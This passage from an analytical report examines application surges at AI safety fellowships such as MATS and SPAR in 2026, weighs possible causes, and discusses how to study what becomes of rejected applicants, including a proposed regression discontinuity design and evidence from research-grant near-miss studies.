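| MATS, winter 2027 | September 6 | After | – |
| ERA, winter 2027 | September 13 | After | – |

The growth at MATS came too early for either event to have caused it. MATS closed its summer 2026 round on January 18, before Claude Mythos. It received 2,210 applications, 52% more than the previous summer, though some of that increase may come from the change of definition. The total was only 8% above the roughly 2,050 applications expected from the trend across the four previous cohorts.

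The timing of SPAR's growth appears consistent with a response to the break-in, but the dates are uncertain. Kairos doesn't say when the fall 2026 round opened or closed. The deadline a year earlier was August 20, and a similar one in 2026 would have given people several weeks to react to the break-in. But Kairos also says the earlier 2,400 applications came "just six months ago", which taken literally would put the new round in mid-July. In that case, the break-in may have come too late to influence many applicants.

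Kidd estimates that MATS applications grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year, which is 1.18 to 1.30 over six months (the square root of each number). At those rates, SPAR would have gone from 2,400 applications to between 2,840 and 3,130. It received 6,000, which is roughly 3,000 more than expected, or 1.9 to 2.1 times as many. If the rounds were seven months apart, the total is still 1.8 to 2.1 times the expected number.

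SPAR is a different kind of program from MATS, so its normal growth may be different too. The table shows how much this matters.

| Assumed normal growth | Growth over six months | Expected applications | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 1.4 times a year | 1.18 times | 2,840 | 2.1 |
| MATS, 1.7 times a year | 1.30 times | 3,130 | 1.9 |
| SPAR's own previous round | 1.41 times | 3,390 | 1.8 |
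| BlueDot Impact, 4.7 times a year | 2.17 times | 5,200 | 1.2 |

The surge almost disappears in the last row. *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (Kidd, 2025) reported in September 2025 that, according to Josh Landes of BlueDot Impact, applications there were growing 4.7-fold a year. SPAR takes many beginners and could plausibly grow more like a course than a selective fellowship, but it hadn't been growing that fast. At BlueDot's rate, SPAR's roughly 1,700 applicants in fall 2025 would have become about 3,200 by January, and it got 2,400. The third row is therefore the most relevant, although it relies on a single earlier change and on an inferred count for fall 2025.

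### What else could explain SPAR's 6,000 applications?

Seasonal variation is unlikely to explain the excess. If fall rounds normally attracted twice as many people as spring rounds, that would account for all of it. But SPAR's 1,700 applicants in fall 2025 would then have been equivalent to 850 in a spring round, so reaching 2,400 in spring 2026 would have required underlying growth of 2.8 times in about five months. That surge would be bigger than the one being explained, and it would have happened before either of the two events. Comparing fall with fall also removes the seasonal effect. Growth of 1.4 to 1.7 times would have taken SPAR from 1,700 to between 2,400 and 2,900 applications in a year, so the actual number was still at least twice the expected one.

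Extra places can't explain much of it either. SPAR had about 18 applications per project in spring 2026. If it takes 600 people in the fall, at the usual just under four per project, it would have about 155 projects. At the spring application rate, those would draw about 2,900 applications, and SPAR would need around 325 projects to reach 6,000.

Advertising is harder to rule out. OpenAI announced a safety fellowship on April 6, 2026, and people who heard about it may have looked for similar programs. Each new fellowship also posts announcements and asks readers to share them, which promotes the whole field. A program can partly measure the effect of its own advertising. When The Cognitive Revolution promoted MATS in January, it gave listeners a web address made for that episode, so MATS can presumably count the people who used it. Kairos hasn't published anything similar for SPAR.

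The job market may have contributed. Layoffs in government and at technology companies leave experienced people looking for work, and students who fear that AI will reduce entry-level jobs may want to work on AI themselves. These students would also be responding to AI capabilities, but because they worry about their careers, not necessarily about catastrophe. Application counts don't distinguish between these two motives.

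AI-written applications could account for some of the increase, especially since Kairos says many more applications are now weak. But AI help was already common in January, when MATS found signs of it in the answers of 37% of the applicants it checked. For AI to explain an excess of 3,000, about half of the fall applicants would need to have applied only because AI had become better or easier to use since January. That seems like too many, though AI agents that can fill in whole forms make it more plausible than it would have been a year earlier.

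People's own explanations suggest that the news contributed to the increase, but this evidence is limited. Kairos doesn't say how many people mentioned the two events, or whether they did so on SPAR's form. Applicants may also name whatever has been in the headlines lately, even if a friend or a course persuaded them months before. The form would be more informative if it asked when they first considered working on AI safety. If news caused the whole excess, about half of the 6,000 should give a date after January.

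Kairos also reports that more of its participants are dropping out of university to work on AI safety, leaving well-paid jobs in other industries to study it, or campaigning for politicians who care about it. Easier applications can't explain this, since these are much bigger commitments than filling in a form. But Kairos gives no numbers, and its observations come mainly from the most promising people in its programs.

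The dates, the size of the jump and people's stated motives make the news the most likely main cause of SPAR's excess applications. Data from other programs could test this. Kairos says other organizations have also seen sharp increases, but SPAR's is the only large increase that fits the dates and has before-and-after counts. ARENA's applications also rose quickly, by 54% between its seventh and eighth rounds, but without the exact deadlines it's unclear which news events came before the rise.

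MATS could provide the best test of the break-in's effect, because it closed its autumn round on June 7, just before the break-in, and its winter round on September 6, after it. It hasn't published the number of applications for either round. Even with both numbers, the comparison would be imperfect. Autumn 2026 was the first autumn cohort, so nobody knows its normal size, and people rejected in the summer could immediately apply again. MATS could reduce the effect of reapplications by counting only first-time applicants.

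### The resignations and publicity of autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, staff resignations and public warnings about AI companies drew more attention to AI risk. No program seems to have published an application count by early December that would show the effect, and most programs couldn't have recorded much of an effect. Cambridge ERA:AI closed its winter round on September 13, a week after MATS. By October, according to Larkin, many programs had already closed applications for the coming winter. The Future of Life Institute, which funds doctoral students and postdocs, took no fellowship applications that fall. Someone who decided in early October to work on AI safety would have found relatively few fellowships to apply to.

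Anthropic is an exception because it accepts fellowship applications all year, with an October 18 cutoff for people who wanted to start in January. It should know how many arrived each day before, during and after the publicity. Its counts would also show whether criticism of AI companies makes people more or less likely to apply for safety work at one of them.

The next large, regular count will probably be for the summer 2027 cohort of MATS. The trend from the last five cohorts predicts about 3,000 applications, but with so few data points the 95% range is roughly 1,800 to 5,000. If the events of 2026 doubled applications to MATS, as they may have done at SPAR, the total would be about 6,000, clearly outside that range. A 50% increase would bring the total to about 4,500, which ordinary growth could also explain.

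## What became of the people who were turned away?

The field loses people to a shortage of places only if some of those turned away give up. A rejected applicant can apply again, get in another way (through a different program, a doctorate or a job), or give up. Suppose a fellowship turns away 100 qualified people for lack of room. If 50 get a place a year later, 40 find another way in and 10 give up, the shortage has delayed some careers and the field has lost 10 people. If 80 give up, the field has lost 80. The fellowship's application and intake numbers for that cohort would be the same in both cases.

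It can take years to tell whether a rejected applicant has left the field. Kidd has written that many would do best to start a computer science doctorate or build their skills at an ordinary technology company, though this can be deeply unsatisfying for someone who expects very powerful AI soon. Someone who followed this advice would seem to have left AI safety after one year but might be back after five. Kidd also suspects that AI safety has fewer second choices than most careers. People rejected by Harvard or Google can usually find a similar university or company.

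### People who applied to MATS again

Reapplication is the only one of the three outcomes with good public data. Of about 2,200 applicants to the summer 2026 MATS cohort, 569 said they had applied before. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares 567 of them with first-time applicants.

| | Returning | First-time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 567 | 1,633 | – |
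| Reached Stage 3 in the empirical track | 278 (49%) | 513 (31%) | 1.6 |
| Ranked by a stream, out of those who reached that stage | 72 (25.9%) | 75 (14.6%) | 1.8 |
| Ranked by a stream, out of all applicants | 86 (15.2%) | 102 (6.2%) | 2.4 |

Returning applicants made up 26% of the pool but 46% of the people whom a stream ranked. For many of those 86 people, an earlier rejection had probably been a delay. (A few may have withdrawn the first time, or taken part before.)

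Judging by MATS's figures for the empirical track, the streams' choices contributed at least as much to the gap as the earlier screening did. Returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely to reach Stage 3 and, once there, 1.8 times as likely to be ranked. (MATS doesn't give the number of returning applicants who chose that track, so the first ratio is approximate.) MATS concludes instead that most of the gap arose before Stage 3 and that the streams didn't see the two groups very differently. The two groups had nearly the same average automated score at Stage 3, 2.51 and 2.44. Presumably, either mentors noticed something the scores didn't measure or returning applicants were better at choosing streams that suited them.

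None of this shows that rejected applicants improve by waiting and trying again. Suppose a program rejects 20 strong applicants and 80 weak ones. If half of the strong applicants and one in eight of the weak ones reapply, ten of each return. Strong applicants then make up half of the returning group, compared with a fifth of those rejected, even though no one has improved. MATS lists such self-selection as a possible explanation, along with clearer thinking about AI safety and practice at filling in the form. Selection could also work in the other direction, since the best rejected applicants may find jobs and never need to reapply.

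Most of the people MATS had recently rejected did not come back for that round. For the summer 2025 cohort alone, MATS turned away more than 1,300 people who had completed an application. Even if all 569 returning applicants came from that group, they would make up less than half of it. The others may have joined another program, waited for a later cohort or given up, but the MATS data don't show which. The form recorded only whether someone had applied before, not when. MATS now recommends recording each returning applicant's earlier cohort and result. That would help to separate improvement from self-selection, but it wouldn't cover people who never return.

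### An audit of 17 programs

In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited the evidence that 17 talent programs publish about their results. The programs included MATS, SPAR, ARENA, AI Safety Camp, BlueDot Impact and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a follow-up of its rejected applicants or of any other comparison group. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims about alumni.

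Career figures for alumni are hard to interpret without a comparison group. MATS reports that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work on AI safety. If 70% of the people it narrowly rejected did the same, a place in the program made little difference to whether someone entered the field. If only 20% did, the field lost many of the people MATS had no room for. Thomas-Walters noticed that 30% of MATS alumni in one survey would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might well have entered the field anyway. MATS has since surveyed its alumni again, but it warns that the 123 respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful, and that their opinions about what the program did for them are not a controlled estimate of its effect.

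Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. The evidence may therefore be better than the audit could show, but outsiders can't check it. Kidd at first doubted that an independent analysis would necessarily improve on the funder's own. After objections, Kidd agreed that one by a capable team would obviously be preferable, but thought it would need experts in AI safety strategy, whom even grantmakers struggle to hire. Expertise matters because the real aim is to reduce a risk that nobody can observe directly, and simple measures such as jobs and papers may mislead. This is a fair objection to judging a program's ultimate value by those measures, but a weaker reason not to find out where rejected applicants work, which takes little knowledge of AI safety.

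Kidd also said that MATS mainly tries to get people into the field faster and doesn't count only those who would never have entered without it. Thomas-Walters answered that this makes a study easier, because researchers could compare how long accepted and rejected applicants took to find their first AI safety job.

Another commenter proposed that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round and then follow everyone. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who want to pick their own fellows, and that worse selection would waste the best mentors' time when there may be only a few years left. The results would also take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters pointed out that a study of past applicants would avoid these problems because it wouldn't change admissions.

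In response to the audit, ML4Good published an impact assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

### How a study of near misses would work

Thomas-Walters recommends a *regression discontinuity* study, which compares people just above an admission line with people just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike except that one was admitted, especially since application scores predict performance so weakly. For a fellowship, the study would have four steps:

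1. The researchers choose an outcome before they see any data. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Both are usually visible online, so the study wouldn't depend on rejected people answering a survey.
2. They collect old application scores and calculate each person's distance from the line in that cohort.
3. They look up what the people near the line are doing now. Whoever does this should not know who got in.
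4. They fit one trend to the people above the line and another to those below, extend both to the line, and measure the gap between them:

effect of admission = expected outcome just above the line − expected outcome just below it

The trends matter because people with higher scores would probably have done somewhat better anyway. If 60% of people just above the cutoff work on AI safety and 45% of those just below it do, admission raised the share by 15 percentage points. The 45% would also be valuable on its own, as a measure of how many narrowly rejected applicants still got into the field.

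*The Regression Discontinuity Design* (Cattaneo, Titiunik and Vazquez-Bare, 2020) explains that the method works if everything else that affects the outcome changes smoothly around the admission cutoff. It would fail if staff raised the scores of borderline candidates they liked. Researchers can look for signs of this, such as an unusual number of scores just above the cutoff, or a sudden jump at the cutoff in how much applicants had published before applying.

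The researchers should also group people by the program's first decision, even if some later declined and others got in from the waiting list. Dropping everyone who declined might remove the people who had found better jobs. The researchers can adjust for the declines and late admissions afterwards. Suppose 85% of the people accepted at first took part, and 15% of the others eventually did too. Participation then differs by 70 points, so a 15-point gap in outcomes implies that taking part had an effect of about 21 points (15 ÷ 0.7).

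MATS would be difficult to study in this way because its score mainly decides who can apply to streams, not who gets in. For summer 2026, MATS reports that streams ranked none of the 14 people in the empirical track who barely advanced on their scores, so neither they nor the people just below the cutoff got places. Some applicants also advanced by other routes. Streams ranked five of the 14 who advanced because of excellent coding tests.

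A better study would use the streams' own rankings to compare the last people who received offers from each stream with the first people on its waiting list. But the MATS waiting list that summer would provide at most 63 people who narrowly missed an offer.

That is too few for a reliable answer. The table shows the 95% margin of error for a simple comparison in which the true shares are 60% and 45%.

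| People on each side of the line | Margin of error on the 15-point gap |
|---|---|
| 10 (one small fellowship) | ±43 points |
| 63 (one MATS cohort) | ±17 points |
| 200 | ±10 points |
| 500 | ±6 points |

With 63 people on each side of the line, a study could easily miss a real effect of 15 points. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 170 on each side, or nearly three cohorts like that one, and fitting trends would require more. A single program could include people further from the line, but as Cattaneo and colleagues explain, this increases precision at the risk of bias, because the fitted trend has to hold over a larger range of scores.

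Small fellowships would therefore have to pool their data, measuring each applicant's score relative to the admission cutoff for their own cohort. The result would be an average across programs, so it couldn't show which program helped most. Programs would also need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use the scores for research, because they collected the scores to make admission decisions.

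Another objection, from someone at ML4Good, was that studying borderline applicants reveals little about the top three people in a cohort. They expect those three often to have more impact than all the others combined. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to succeed without the program. Borderline applicants are the right group to study when judging a shortage of places, because they are the ones who would get in if a program grew slightly.

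### Near misses in other fields

The clearest results come from research grants. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied Dutch grants of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. It compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked rejected applicants.

| Later result | Narrow winners | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a midcareer grant | 59% | 40% |
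| Won a midcareer grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more on average in grants after the first one, but winning produced no visible increase in their publications or citations.

Part of the difference arose because near misses were less likely to apply for the midcareer grant. Among those who did apply, 44% of the narrow winners succeeded (26 ÷ 59), compared with 25% of the near misses (10 ÷ 40). If near misses had applied as often as winners but kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%. Lower application rates therefore explain roughly 5 of the 16 percentage points, or about 8 using the winners' success rate. Bol and colleagues found that near misses were no more likely than winners to have left academia or the country. They suggest telling unsuccessful applicants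 how close they came, which costs almost nothing. Lateral Workshop already does something similar by sending its top rejected applicants a different email.

A rejection can also make people leave. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed getting an R01 grant from the NIH with 561 who narrowly won one. They estimated that a near miss added 12.6 percentage points to a scientist's chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years, though some of these people may have continued their research with other funding. In the first five years, 16.1% of the papers by near misses who stayed were highly cited, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. Wang and colleagues believe that failure itself made these scientists better.

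A larger study casts doubt on that explanation and suggests that the Dutch effect was unusually large. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) repeated both analyses with data from 14 funding programs in Europe and North America. *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* reports that early winners had a later advantage across several funders and countries. But the advantage was small near the funding line, where 20% of winners and 18% of near misses received a later grant. Near misses who reapplied wrote better papers, but probably because of who chose to reapply. The same problem affects the figures for returning MATS applicants.

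Teach For America, which places graduates in schools in poor areas for two years, is more like a fellowship because it recruits people into a career. Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, found that taking part made people 43.3 percentage points more likely to work in education a year after they finished. Their main analysis used one cohort, and only 31.2% of the people they contacted answered. Mo and Conn (2017), in *A Quasi-Experimental Study of National Service*, surveyed more than 32,000 applicants from 2007 to 2015, but they studied how the work changed people's beliefs.

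The effect of an AI safety fellowship on careers is probably smaller than 43 points. Most Teach For America applicants wouldn't have gone into teaching without it, while many fellowship applicants have already decided to work on AI safety. Those who are rejected can also apply to one of more than 20 other fellowships within months, whereas the Dutch researchers were competing for their country's main source of early-career funding. But the Dutch researchers who narrowly missed out had already spent years in academia, and most stayed there. A software engineer who has spent a few weekends on AI safety can easily drop it, so rejection may drive out more beginners than established scientists.

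Even a well-run study of near misses could overstate how many people the field loses. Suppose two similar applicants want the same research job, and the one who narrowly got into a fellowship is hired because of it. The study would count the accepted applicant as a success and the rejected one as a failure, but the employer would have filled the job either way. This could happen often, since there are far more fellows than new jobs each year. To measure it, researchers would also have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead.
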